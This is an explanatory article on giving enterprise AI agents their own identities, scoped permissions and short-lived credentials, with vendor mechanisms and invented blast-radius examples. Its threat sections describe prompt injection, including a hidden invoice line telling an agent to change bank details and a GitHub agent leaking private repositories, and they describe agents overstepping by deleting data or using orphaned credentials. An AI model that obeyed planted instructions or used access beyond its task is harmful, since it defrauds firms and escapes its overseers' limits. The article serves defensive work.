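# Giving AI agents their own scoped identities and credentials in the enterprise directory

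## What an AI agent signs in with, and how far one account can reach

Agent identity management means giving each AI agent in an organisation its own account, permissions and way of signing in. The common alternative is to run agents through an employee's login or an account that several programs share. An AI agent here is a program in which a language model chooses the next step towards a goal and carries it out with tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, query a database, send a message or run a command. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides these tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something outside the agent. In a company, most tools connect to systems with access controls, so the agent needs some account before it can do anything useful.

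Identity and access management is decades old, but official guidance on applying it to AI agents is much newer. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a consultation with a draft by four of its staff, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how existing identity standards should apply to agents. Their open questions included how to give an agent no more access than it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to limit the damage once an attacker has fed it malicious instructions. Vendors already sell products for this, and Microsoft offers a dedicated type of account for agents in Entra, its directory product.

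### Directories, principals and tokens

A directory, which vendors also call an identity provider, is the central system that records an organisation's users, groups and software identities and issues their sign-in tokens. Microsoft Entra ID and Okta are examples. In a cloud directory, each customer organisation has a separate instance called a tenant. A principal is any identity to which an administrator can grant permissions, whether it stands for a person or for software. An employee's user account is a principal, and so is a service account, a general-purpose software identity that several programs often share. Entra uses the term service principal for the record of an application's identity within a tenant. An agent identity is a principal that exists for one AI agent and that nothing else uses.

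A program that has to read a firm's accounts ledger must first authenticate, which means using a credential (a password, a secret string, a cryptographic key or a certificate) to prove to the directory which principal it is. If the proof holds, the directory issues an access token, a signed pass with an expiry time. The program then uses the token to call the ledger's API, the interface that the ledger offers to other programs. Microsoft's *Authentication and authorization basics* describes this sequence. The ledger checks the token's signature, its expiry time and the permissions that go with it, then decides whether to carry out the request, a step called authorisation.

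The ledger does not check why a program sent a request. With most tokens, it does not check which program sent it either, because they are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A bound token works only for the holder of a particular private key, so a stolen copy is useless without that key. Many services also accept an API key, a fixed string that works without any exchange with the directory. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 NIST blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who helped write the NIST draft, criticises this practice. It says that an API key does not prove identity and opens a service broadly, with no way to allow an agent one function and withhold another. Some services do let a customer restrict a key, but the criticism fits the keys that people tend to copy into a prototype.

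A scope is the stated limit on what a token or permission allows, such as reading mail but not sending it. A role is a named set of permissions that an administrator assigns together, so everyone with the accounts clerk role can do the same things.

For agents, a good deal turns on whether a permission is an application permission or a delegated permission. An agent holds an application permission in its own right, with no user involved, and signs in with its own identifier and secret, as Microsoft explains. A delegated permission lets the agent act on behalf of a signed-in user and stops at that user's own rights. Microsoft illustrates the gap with a permission named Files.Read.All, which exists in both forms. An application with the delegated form can read the files that the signed-in user can open. With the application form it can read any file in the tenant. (The same documentation also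 calls delegated permissions "scopes" and application permissions "app roles", which causes some confusion in admin consoles.)

With delegated access, a request succeeds only if the application has the permission and the user has the right. The same agent can therefore do much more for a finance director than for an intern. In its planning guide, Microsoft matches application permissions to agents that run in the background or on a schedule, and delegated permissions to agents that work with a signed-in user. Some agents need both, such as one that synchronises records overnight and answers employees' questions during the day.

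### Why agents end up on shared accounts

Speed explains much of it. Somebody has to create, approve and configure a new principal, while an existing service account is ready to use. Fisher and Galluzzo say that long-lived keys and tokens are often the fastest way to get a prototype running. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, a column by an executive at the identity-software company JumpCloud, describes how such a prototype reaches production. A team lends an agent an existing service account or API key to show that the agent is worth having. The pilot goes into production with the original token still active, and the agent gets broader permissions with each new task. The columnist has a product to sell, but NIST's post, which draws on public comments on the draft, describes the same shortcuts.

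Microsoft says an agent that needs an Exchange mailbox or a Teams channel must have a user account. The quick fix is to lend it an employee's, but Microsoft advises against ordinary user accounts for agents, partly because the rules that protect human sign-ins, such as requiring a second factor or a company-managed device, fail when the account belongs to software. It instead offers a special user account paired with a single agent identity. Agents on a developer's laptop raise a related problem because it is convenient to run them under the developer's own account. NIST objects that such an agent impersonates the user and acts with broad access.

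Static keys and shared accounts are convenient, but they make an agent's actions harder to trace. SC Media, a security trade publication, describes an agent that processes expense reports with one static key. The log shows that "agent-service-account" called the expenses API, but not whose expense claim led to the call. If three agents use the account, the log also does not show which one made the call.

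To stop one misbehaving agent on a shared account, an administrator must either disable the account or replace its credential. Disabling the account also stops every other program that depends on it. Replacing the credential means giving the new one to every program except that agent, which requires a list of those programs. Either choice gives people a reason to wait during an incident.

Programs that share an account also can't have separate limits. The directory grants permissions to the account, so the account must have every permission that any of its programs needs, and each program then gets all of them. Microsoft gives similar reasons for creating several agent identities: investigators must be able to trace actions to one agent, agents are added and removed independently, or agents have distinct duties. It recommends a single identity for agents that are interchangeable copies of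 the same code.

### Theft, hijacking and overstepping

A thief can copy an agent's credential, an outsider can hijack the agent through the text it reads, or the agent can do harm with no outsider involved. Descriptions of "agent compromise" often fail to distinguish these cases, although the defences differ.

NIST warns that keys often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. Someone who finds an agent's key there can use it from another machine, without involving the agent. Better authentication helps, because a token that expires within the hour gives the thief little time and a bound token is useless without the private key. But the directory still has fewer clues than it would with a stolen employee password because, as Microsoft points out, agents usually present no second factor, managed device or location for it to check.

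Attackers hijack agents through prompt injection, in which text planted in material an agent reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably separate the two. Kim and colleagues describe a direct form, in which the attacker controls part of the input that the agent receives as a request, and an indirect form, in which the attacker leaves instructions in a web page or document for the agent to retrieve. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains a line, in white type on a white background, telling whoever processes it to change the bank details on file. If the agent complies, it signs in with its own credential, receives a genuine token and sends the ledger a well-formed request. ITPro reports that researchers did something similar on GitHub, manipulating an agent into publishing material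 from private repositories in public comments.

An agent can also overstep without an attacker involved. Its instructions are usually broad, and it may try several ways to reach its goal. NIST says an agent with wide access may use unexpected tools or data and end up deleting whole datasets or codebases. The post adds that even a tightly restricted agent may gain unintended access by exploiting a vulnerability or coming across an orphaned credential (one that still works although nobody is responsible for it).

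When an agent is hijacked or oversteps, its sign-in records are still in order. Even if the firm replaced the agent's keys hourly and locked them in dedicated hardware, the ledger would still accept the harmful request as authentic, because the right principal sent it with a valid token. Whether the request succeeds depends on authorisation, meaning whether the agent has permission to change bank details. If the agent needs that permission for its work, a hijacked agent can use it too.

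### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of problem, the "confused deputy", long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company had installed a compiler, a program that translates source code, and had given it permission to write files in its home directory (a file folder, in this case) so that it could save statistics about its own use. Users who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

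Hardy blamed the mixture of authorities. The compiler ran with some authority from the user who invoked it and some from its own licence, and it could not specify which it was using for a given write. Barring it from writing to its home directory could have blocked legitimate output, and barring it from writing to the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files unprotected. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user without rights to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass to the compiler, and could not get the compiler to write to the file just by naming it.

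A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf, and agents fit the description closely. For example, an agent that answers staff questions might hold an application permission to read every file in the tenant. If a junior employee asks it what the directors earn, it opens the payroll file, because its own permission allows it to. Delegated permissions prevent this, because the request runs under the employee's rights and fails. They help less against the white text in the invoice, because the agent may be acting for a clerk who is entitled to change bank details, and the outsider's sentence then uses the clerk's authority as well as the agent's. Agents are also more exposed than Hardy's compiler, because anything they read can cause the error, not just a file name.

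The best-known current label for these problems is "identity and privilege abuse", entry ASI03 in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025). OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released the list in December 2025 after work with more than 100 contributors. *Identity and privilege abuse*, a training lesson from the security vendor Snyk, describes agents as acting with delegated authority, memory and access to tools, often without a distinct identity that anyone can govern. Attackers exploit privileges passed on without limits, cached credentials, and the trust that agents place in each other. *OWASP ASI03*, from the vendor PointGuard AI, adds two attacks. In the first, an attacker gives an agent a fake persona, such as by registering it as "Admin Helper", so that others will trust it. The second is the confused deputy across agents, in which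 the tricked program is a second agent with more privileges.

ASI03 includes both cached credentials and the misuse of valid authority. Better authentication helps only with the first. A product that "addresses ASI03" may deal with either, so a buyer has to ask which. The list reflects expert judgement about which risks are critical, so it doesn't show how often the abuse occurs.

### Reach, blast radius and a worked example

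One way to compare a shared account with separate ones is to count what each can reach. An identity's reach is the set of resource-and-operation pairs it can use, so "ledger-read" and "ledger-write" count as two. Direct reach comes from the identity's own permissions. Total reach also includes whatever the identity can obtain through other identities. For example, if a code repository contains a working key to the ledger, an agent that can read the repository has the ledger in its total reach, even though it has no ledger permissions of its own. The blast radius is the total reach exposed when an agent, credential or administrator is compromised or misbehaves.

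This example uses an invented firm and invented numbers. The firm has five systems: a mailbox, a ledger, customer records, support tickets and a code repository. Each allows reading and writing, which makes 10 pairs of system and permission. Three agents work there. None can obtain another identity's credentials or pass work to another agent, so for now each agent's total reach equals its direct reach.

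| Agent | Pairs it needs | Exposed on a shared account | Exposed with its own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | mailbox-read, ledger-read, ledger-write | 8 | 3 |
| Support agent | customer-read, tickets-read, tickets-write | 8 | 3 |
| Coding agent | repository-read, repository-write | 8 | 2 |

A shared account must hold every pair that any of the three agents needs, which is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 pairs, all except mailbox-write and customer-write. The blast radius is therefore 8 pairs whichever agent fails. With separate identities it is 3, 3 or 2 pairs, a mean of about 2.7 if the three agents are equally likely to fail. They may well not be, since the support agent reads messages from strangers all day, but the average stays between 2 and 3 however the likelihoods are weighted.

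The mean reach falls to exactly a third of the shared account's because the example has three agents and no two need the same pair. If the invoice agent also needed customer-read, the shared account would still hold 8 pairs, but the separate identities would hold 4, 3 and 2, raising the mean to 3. Separate identities therefore reduce reach less when the agents' duties overlap more.

The directory would allow all 8 pairs in every case, but an outsider who hijacks the support agent on the shared account may not be able to use them all. If the agent has no tool for calling the ledger, the outsider cannot easily make it do so. This limit is in the agent's own program, and a new tool or the ability to run commands removes it. It does not apply to a thief who has the shared credential.

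Counting pairs ignores how much harm each one can do. Reading a ticket and paying an invoice count the same, and customer-read counts as one whether it covers a single customer or all of them. Suppose the firm rates ledger-write at 10 and every other pair at 1; these weights, like the firm, are invented. The shared account then exposes 17 points, while separate identities expose 12 through the invoice agent, 3 through the support agent and 2 through the coding agent. The mean falls to a third, as before, but an attacker who hijacks the invoice agent can still do about 70 per cent of the original harm. A separate account does little to reduce this, because the agent needs the dangerous permission for its job. To lower the invoice agent's score, the firm has to narrow what ledger-write allows, for instance by letting the agent enter invoices but not change a supplier's bank details.

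## Finding the agents and the accounts they use

A firm can't split a shared account until it knows which agents sign in with it, and usually no single system lists them. ITPro's columnist notes that agents may arrive as a feature of software the firm already rents, or as an experiment outside the IT department. Help Net Security's *AI agents behave like users, but don't follow the same rules* (2026) reports on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry association, which found organisations' records of agents scattered across identity providers, custom databases, internal registries and outside platforms. To make an inventory, a firm therefore has to collect several partial lists and match them.

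### Where to look

The best place to begin is the directory's list of applications, called "Enterprise applications" in Entra, because it already links principals to their permissions. The inventory should record each entry's creation date, credentials and their expiry dates, last sign-in and permissions. It should also include consent grants, which show the permissions a user or an administrator has allowed an application to use. An employee's grant covers what that employee can access, while an administrator's can cover everyone. Names are not a reliable way to identify agents, because a developer can register one under a name like "test-app-3".

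Cloud providers keep their own service accounts, often outside the company directory. The list should also include those accounts, with their keys and the program that runs under each one. Bills can help find other agents, because many agents call a language model hosted by an outside provider. A team that pays such a provider but has no agent on the list is worth contacting.

The next agents to find are those that employees build on low-code platforms, many of which are features of other products. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* that agents built in customer databases and project trackers often run on employee credentials and bypass device and identity controls. IT Brief New Zealand describes a discovery product from Nudge Security that shows who created each agent and which systems it connects to, and flags credentials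 written into the agent's settings. An administrator without such a product can look for the same details in each platform's console.

One way to find the accounts that agents use is to search code repositories, configuration files and deployment settings for keys, then look up the account behind each key. Agents can also pick up credentials that nobody meant to give them. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that failed to find its configuration file, read the computer's environment variables instead (settings that any program on the machine may be able to read), and leaked live passwords.

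Sign-in logs come last, because they are most useful for finding accounts that the other lists don't explain. Entra logs the sign-ins of service principals separately from those of people. API keys that work without the directory leave no entry in its sign-in logs, so finding their use requires the logs of the systems that accept them. The next step is to match all the lists by account identifier or key, not by name.

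### What to record for each agent

In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials*, Roy Katmor, chief executive of the security company Orchid, proposes recording each agent's owner and purpose, tools, credentials, effective authority, and runtime behaviour. Effective authority, or effective permissions, means everything the agent's account can do, including what its groups and roles allow. This is often more than anyone requested when registering the account.

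The record below is for the invented firm's support agent. It splits responsibility for the agent between a sponsor, who is accountable for the agent's purpose, and an owner, who has technical control of its identity.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | Head of customer support |
| Owner | Integrations engineer |
| Purpose | Answers customers' questions and updates their tickets |
| Where it runs | Helpdesk vendor's agent platform; starts on each new ticket |
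| Tools | Look up customer, search tickets, reply to ticket |
| Credential | Secret for the shared account; 14 months old, no expiry date, stored in the platform's settings |
| Who else uses it | Invoice agent, coding agent |
| Effective permissions | mailbox-read, ledger-read, ledger-write, customer-read, tickets-read, tickets-write, repository-read, repository-write |
| Observed use, last 90 days | customer-read, tickets-read, tickets-write |
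| Reads text from outsiders | Yes, in every ticket |

To fill in the entry for observed use, the firm would need the platform's run history, which lists the tools this agent called, because the directory's log records only the shared account. An empty sponsor field is itself a finding, and the firm should fill it before working on the agent's permissions.

### Shared accounts, borrowed logins and builders' credentials

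The clearest sign of a shared account is that it signs in from several unrelated machines, or uses systems no single job would combine, such as the ledger and the code repository. Ten copies of one agent can also sign in from ten machines, so an administrator should also check which program runs on each. Some directories accept several secrets for one account and log which secret each sign-in used. In those directories, an administrator can find out which programs share the account by giving each known program its own new secret. Any sign-in that still uses the old secret then comes from a program nobody had listed or from someone who stole the secret.

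An agent using an employee's login looks like a person behaving unusually. The account may sign in every five minutes through the night, connect from a data centre, or stay active while its owner is on holiday. An exemption from multi-factor authentication is another clue.

Agents that run with their builder's credentials are harder to spot, because the builder authorised the connection. For example, an employee might build an agent on a platform, connect it to the customer database under their own account, and share it with the team. Every colleague's request then runs with the builder's rights, and the database log shows the builder's name. The agent's connection settings should show whose account it uses. Another way to check is to have a colleague with fewer rights ask the agent for a harmless test file that only the builder can open. If the agent returns the file, it is not using the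 colleague's rights.

### Permissions granted and permissions used

A reviewer can compare the agent's effective permissions with its logged activity by listing both as pairs of resource and operation. Pairs that the agent has permission to use but that don't appear in the logs are candidates for removal. The support agent has 8 pairs and uses 3, which leaves 5 candidates.

If the firm runs the same comparison on the shared account as a whole, it finds nothing to remove, because the three agents together use all 8 pairs. It finds the surplus only by checking each agent separately. The support agent doesn't use 5 of the pairs, the invoice agent doesn't use 5, and the coding agent doesn't use 6.

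An agent's logs don't reliably show which permissions it needs. Some systems record changes but not reads unless an administrator turns on read logging, so a permission the agent uses hourly may look idle. An agent that has overstepped its role also leaves log entries, so an entry doesn't prove that the agent needs the permission it used. Comparing the logs with the purpose stated in the agent's record guards against both errors.

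The period the log covers also matters. Suppose the invoice agent reads the customer records on one day each year, to prepare year-end statements. A random 90-day window has about a one in four chance (90/365) of including that day. If the log misses it, the firm would conclude that the agent doesn't need the permission, remove it, and learn of the mistake at year-end.

Short windows also make working agents look abandoned. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports an analysis by Arrakis Security of thousands of agents in its customers' systems. About 76 per cent of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44 per cent had not run for 180. Some agents run only quarterly, and these would fail the 60-day test for about one month in every three. The 180-day figure is better evidence of neglect, though it could still include agents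 that run once a year.

Keeping 13 months of logs covers a yearly cycle. If the firm has only 90 days of logs, it can ask the sponsor what happens at quarter-end and year-end, remove the doubtful permission on a trial basis, and watch for refused requests. The trial needs a date, since organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better but rarely do, according to an executive at the security company Illumio quoted in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026).

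### What surveys show about current practice

The most detailed survey of how organisations identify their agents comes from the CSA. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports 228 responses from IT and security professionals, whom the CSA surveyed online in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the project and helped to write the questions. One question was how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action, and respondents could give several answers:

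| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

Because the answers overlap, the 36 per cent includes organisations that give some agents their own identity and run others on a shared account. Only 18 per cent said the agent's own permissions typically determine its access.

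In the same survey, Baron found that 32 per cent of respondents could distinguish agents' actions from people's "very clearly". The widely repeated figure that 68 per cent of organisations can't tell them apart counts everyone else. The press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), omitted the "very" from its headline. In addition, 69 per cent of respondents agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator, though only 25 per cent agreed strongly. So the survey supports a weaker claim, that about a third of respondents were fully confident of telling the two apart. The 228 respondents chose to answer an online survey, so they were not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

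Postman, which sells tools for building APIs, ran a much larger survey of developers, architects and executives. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about a third of the companies give every agent its own identity and fewer than a quarter keep a list of their agents. *AIエージェントが増えるのに「人間向けAPIのまま」では何が問題か*, from the Japanese publisher ITmedia, reports from the same survey that, of 8,953 respondents, 39.7 per cent had not started on credentials and identity for agents, 30.1 per cent let agents share the credentials of ordinary API clients, and 22.1 per cent left credentials in environment variables or in the plain-text files that set them.

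Answers can differ widely depending on how a question is worded, even within one survey. Zorz reports that 84 per cent of 1,100 decision-makers said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49 per cent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

Lists of agents are no more common than separate identities. In another CSA survey, which the vendor Strata Identity commissioned, 21 per cent of organisations kept a real-time registry of their agents and 32 per cent kept a record that was not updated in real time (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). There is less evidence for 2025. The World Economic Forum (2025) cites an Okta survey of 260 executives in which 10 per cent had a well-developed strategy for non-human and agent identities. That figure can't serve as a baseline for measuring progress, because having a strategy doesn't mean that each agent has its own identity.

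These surveys are decent evidence of what security staff believe and worry about, but not of how many agents run on shared accounts, because respondents whose firms have no inventory are guessing and most of the sponsors sell a remedy. Vendors' records of real agents, such as Arrakis's, don't rely on guesses but cover only the vendor's customers. It seems safe to say that only a minority of organisations, perhaps a third, give every agent its own identity, and that shared accounts are common.

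### Which shared accounts to split first

An organization should rank its shared accounts by reach and by how much text from outsiders their agents read. Accounts that score high on both should come first, as in the GitHub case that ITPro describes, where the agent read text that strangers could post and could also open private repositories. After those, reach should usually decide the order, because exposure to outsiders' text mainly raises the risk of hijacking, while wide reach makes hijacking, theft and overstepping all worse.

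VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* recommends starting with the agents that touch production systems. In its survey, 47 of the 74 companies that let agents share credentials had an incident or near-miss, compared with 9 of the 22 where every agent had its own identity. The second group is small, so the difference could be due to chance. The number of agents could also explain it, since companies with more agents may share more credentials and have more incidents.

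The order in which agents move out of a shared account also matters. In the invented firm, each of the three agents exposes 17 points of harm while they share an account, counting ledger-write as 10 and every other pair as 1. Moving the invoice agent first takes ledger-write out of the shared account, so the invoice agent exposes 12 points and the other two expose 5 each, a mean of about 7.3. If the firm instead starts with the support agent because it reads the most text from strangers, that agent's exposure falls to 3 points, but the invoice and coding agents stay at 14 each, a mean of about 10.3. Unless the support agent is far more likely to fail than the others, it is better to start with the agent that needs the most dangerous permission, because that takes the permission away from every agent that doesn't need it.

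The gain depends on two steps that are easy to forget. Once the invoice agent has left the shared account, an administrator has to remove ledger-write from that account, or the remaining agents keep it. The administrator also has to replace the account's credential and give the new one only to the remaining agents, or the invoice agent can still use the old one.

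## Creating a separate identity for each agent

Before creating any principals, a firm has to decide what counts as one agent. A support agent may run as several identical copies, and each copy may handle dozens of tickets a day. "One identity per agent" could therefore mean one for the support agent as a whole, one for each running copy, or one for each ticket.

### What counts as one agent

Suppose the invented firm runs 10 copies of its support agent, which together handle 400 tickets a day, and one copy each of its invoice and coding agents. Creating one identity for each kind of agent would add 3 principals to the directory, while creating one for each running copy would add 12. Creating one for each ticket would add 146,000 a year for the support agent alone.

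Giving each copy of an agent its own identity would let the log show which copy sent a request, and let an administrator stop that copy alone. Microsoft sees no benefit in this for audit, access control or accountability, which slightly overstates the case, because investigators would want to know which copy acted if someone had tampered with only one. But they can find that out from a run number in the agent's own log, without another principal. Stopping one copy also achieves little if the others read the same queue with the same permissions, since text planted in the queue that hijacked one copy can hijack the next.

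Elsewhere, Microsoft tells customers to create a unique identity for each "agent instance", meaning an agent deployed for a separate purpose, so the apparent conflict with the earlier advice is mostly one of vocabulary. In Microsoft's example, a company runs one sales assistant for North America and another for South America. Each gets its own identity, however many copies of it are running. The same approach works for an agent that serves several departments, if each department needs different permissions or wants to switch its agent off independently. Microsoft's design guide puts the practical number of identities for this pattern at tens to low hundreds.

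An identity can also last for a single task. Microsoft describes a version in which an orchestrator (an agent that hands out work to other agents) creates a temporary identity for one job and deletes it when the session ends, so a stolen or hijacked identity stops working then too. However, creating the identity takes an unpredictable amount of time, and Microsoft considers one identity per meeting or document impractical at high volume. A short lifetime also doesn't limit what an identity can reach while it exists. If the support agent had a new identity for each ticket and each one could read every customer's record, a hijacked agent could still read them all while the ticket was open.

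Microsoft (2026) recommends keeping the identity stable and making the privileges temporary. The invoice agent, for example, could always have permission to read the ledger but receive permission to write to it only for its payment run. This limits how long the write permission can be misused, as a temporary identity would, while the agent keeps one name in the log and the sponsor has one record to review.

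Microsoft advises against creating more identities to keep users' conversations apart, because an agent's memory is typically a shared store from which the program retrieves only the current session's data. Using one identity avoids creating many principals, but that identity can still read the whole store, so conversations stay separate only if the program filters correctly.

For most firms, one identity per job is a sensible default, with separate identities for parts of the job that need different permissions or sponsors.

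### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which Microsoft has made generally available, represents an agent with three kinds of object in the directory and an optional fourth:

| Object | What it does | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Serves as the template for a kind of agent and holds the credential | One for each group of agents that can safely share a credential |
| Blueprint principal | Represents the blueprint in a tenant and creates agent identities there | One in each tenant that uses the blueprint |
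| Agent identity | Acts as the agent's principal and holds its permissions, but has no credential | One or more for each blueprint |
| Agent user | Gives the agent a user account, for systems such as Exchange that require one | At most one for each agent identity |

The blueprint and blueprint principal have close equivalents in Entra's older system for ordinary applications. Compass Security (2026) compares the blueprint to an app registration, which defines an application, and the blueprint principal to an enterprise application, which represents it in a tenant. But the blueprint principal mainly manages agent identities and doesn't act as the agent itself. According to Microsoft, a blueprint can do nothing in the tenant except create or remove agent identities.

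All agent identities under a blueprint authenticate with that blueprint's credential, so the number of blueprints matters as well as the number of identities. Microsoft recommends one blueprint per trust boundary, meaning a group of agents that one break-in would expose together because they share a runtime, secrets, files and a network. The invented firm's support agent runs on a helpdesk vendor's platform, so it needs its own blueprint. The other two agents should also have separate blueprints, but these won't help much if both agents run on one server. If the coding agent can run commands there, it might find the invoice agent's credential on the disk, so the firm would also have to move one of them to another server.

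Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) describes how an administrator creates agent identities in the Entra admin centre. Entering a name under "New agent blueprint" creates the blueprint, its principal and a first agent identity, and the administrator can then add more identities under the same blueprint. In June 2026, creating an agent user still required a call to Microsoft's API.

Some Microsoft products create agent identities automatically. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio, a low-code tool for building agents, gives each new agent an identity and records its creator as the sponsor. However, the creator isn't always the right person to answer for the agent's purpose.

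A developer used to the older system may mistakenly register the agent as an ordinary application. Microsoft warns that calling such a registration an "agent identity" doesn't make it one. The registration has no sponsor, and Entra doesn't govern it as an agent. Reviewers should therefore check the object's type, not its name.

Datadog reports a limit of 250 agent identities per blueprint in each tenant. Microsoft applies this limit only to non-Microsoft management platforms that use application permissions, and exempts its own platforms and requests made under a user's authority. A platform subject to the limit would reach it on the first day if it created an identity for each of the firm's 400 tickets and didn't delete any.

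### The two-step token exchange

An agent identity has no credential, so it can't sign in directly. The program that runs the agent gets an access token in two requests, which Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* sets out for an agent acting in its own right:

1. The program sends Entra the blueprint's identifier and credential, and names the agent identity it wants to act as. Entra returns an exchange token, which Microsoft calls T1.
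2. The program sends T1 back to Entra as its proof of identity, this time under the agent identity's own identifier, and names the system it wants to call. Entra returns an access token for that system, issued to the agent identity.

The invoice agent's program would then present the access token to the ledger. The ledger checks the invoice agent's permissions, not the blueprint's, and can record the agent's name in its log.

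Between the two requests, Entra checks that T1 belongs to the right blueprint and agent identity. Entra Diff's *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026) records an August 2026 correction to a detail of this check in Microsoft's documentation. The old text gave the blueprint as T1's audience, which is the system a token is meant for. According to the corrected text, the audience is Entra's token-exchange service, and Entra checks two other fields. One must identify the blueprint, and the other must match the agent identity making the request. A copy of the support agent's T1 should therefore be useless for getting a token as the invoice agent, even if both agents have the same blueprint.

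Few developers need to write these requests themselves, and Microsoft recommends its software libraries because hand-written requests are prone to error. Microsoft asks for the agent identity's client ID in the first request, while Datadog uses the identity's object ID. For an agent identity, the two always have the same value.

In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building and hosting agents, the hosting service handles the whole exchange. Microsoft says failures there usually come from missing roles, roles assigned to the wrong identity, or the wrong audience. The audience must be the system that holds the data, such as Azure Storage, not the tool server through which the agent reaches it. If the audience is wrong, the call fails even when the agent has the right role.

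Agents that act for a signed-in user follow a related exchange that also carries the user's token.

### Google Cloud Agent Identity

Google Cloud ties an agent's identity to the place where the agent runs. It builds the identity on SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for naming and authenticating running software. The agent's SPIFFE name combines the organisation's domain, the Google service that hosts the agent, and the full path to the hosting resource. Administrators grant permissions directly to that name.

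The developer has to request such an identity when creating the agent. *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, Google Cloud's guide for its agent hosting service, shows this as a single setting in the deployment command. An administrator can also create the identity and assign its permissions before any code exists, so the agent never has to run on a borrowed account while approval is pending.

When the agent is deployed, Google Cloud issues it an X.509 certificate, a signed file that ties a name to a cryptographic key. Each certificate is valid for 24 hours, and Google replaces it automatically. The agent uses the certificate to request bound access tokens for Google's services.

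Binding usually works by putting a fingerprint of the certificate in the token. When the agent calls a service, it also proves that it has the certificate's private key, using mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides authenticate. The service compares the certificate with the fingerprint and refuses the request if they don't match. Google enforces this by default, so a token used outside the agent's runtime produces an error. Developers can turn this off to let agents share tokens, but Google strongly discourages it. Binding doesn't protect against a hijacked agent or a malicious tool running next to it, because both are in the right runtime and have the key.

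When an agent's identity is tied to its hosting resource, replacing the resource also replaces the identity. Google Cloud explains that if someone deletes an agent and redeploys the same code under the same display name, the new agent gets a new identity and none of the old permissions. The old grants remain in the access policies, inactive, until someone removes them. Updating the existing resource avoids both problems.

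### AWS, and agents hosted elsewhere

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses separate mechanisms for an agent's access to AWS and to outside services. According to AWS's *Understanding workload identities*, an agent deployed on the AgentCore Runtime hosting service automatically receives a workload identity, which is its own identity in AWS's directory of agents. An administrator can manually create one for an agent hosted elsewhere. The agent uses this identity to get a token, which gives it access to the credentials it needs for outside services.

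The agent accesses AWS's own storage and databases through an execution role, a set of permissions that the administrator chooses when creating the runtime. AWS says the role's permissions apply to everything the agent does, although the agent's code can request temporary credentials with narrower permissions for a particular tool.

Two agents on AWS can therefore have different workload identities but the same execution role, in which case each can reach everything there that the role allows. To confirm that agents are separate, a reviewer has to check both their workload identities and their execution roles.

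An agent on a company's own servers can use SPIFFE without a cloud provider's version of it. SPIRE, the software most often used with the standard, issues the credentials. According to TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, SPIRE first verifies the machine, using evidence such as an identity document from the cloud provider. It then compares the running program with entries that an administrator has registered. If one matches, SPIRE issues a short-lived identity document in the program's SPIFFE name. The administrator doesn't have to put a secret on the machine beforehand for the agent to use.

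These documents often last less than an hour, and SPIRE renews them automatically. TrueFoundry notes that each running copy can have its own document for the same stable name, so an administrator can tell copies apart without giving each a separate set of permissions. Deleting the registered entry stops the renewals, but documents SPIRE has already issued work until they expire.

SPIFFE is better suited to identifying programs than people. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) explains why the company doesn't issue a SPIFFE certificate to each user of an agent. SPIRE manages long-lived programs that register when someone deploys them, whereas users come and go with each login. Red Hat therefore uses SPIFFE to identify the service making a call and a separate token to identify the user it is acting for.

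Entra can be the directory for agents hosted outside Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft publishes guides for connecting agents on AWS, Google Cloud and the automation platform n8n to Agent ID. A firm with agents in several clouds can keep one main list of them, though each agent may still need a local identity to use its host's own services.

### How the systems differ

| System | Where the credential is | Whether a stolen copy works elsewhere | Whether identities share it |
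|---|---|---|---|
| Entra Agent ID | On the blueprint | A copied secret or private key does; a managed identity leaves no stored secret to copy | Yes, all agent identities under the blueprint |
| Google Cloud Agent Identity | In the agent's runtime, as a 24-hour certificate | Bound tokens don't, unless a developer switches binding off | Not by default |
| AWS AgentCore | In the runtime, as temporary credentials for the execution role | Yes, until they expire, unless a policy limits where they work | Only if an administrator gives agents the same role |
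| SPIFFE with SPIRE | With the running program, as a short-lived identity document | A certificate does if the thief also has its private key, until it expires | No, each running copy can have its own |

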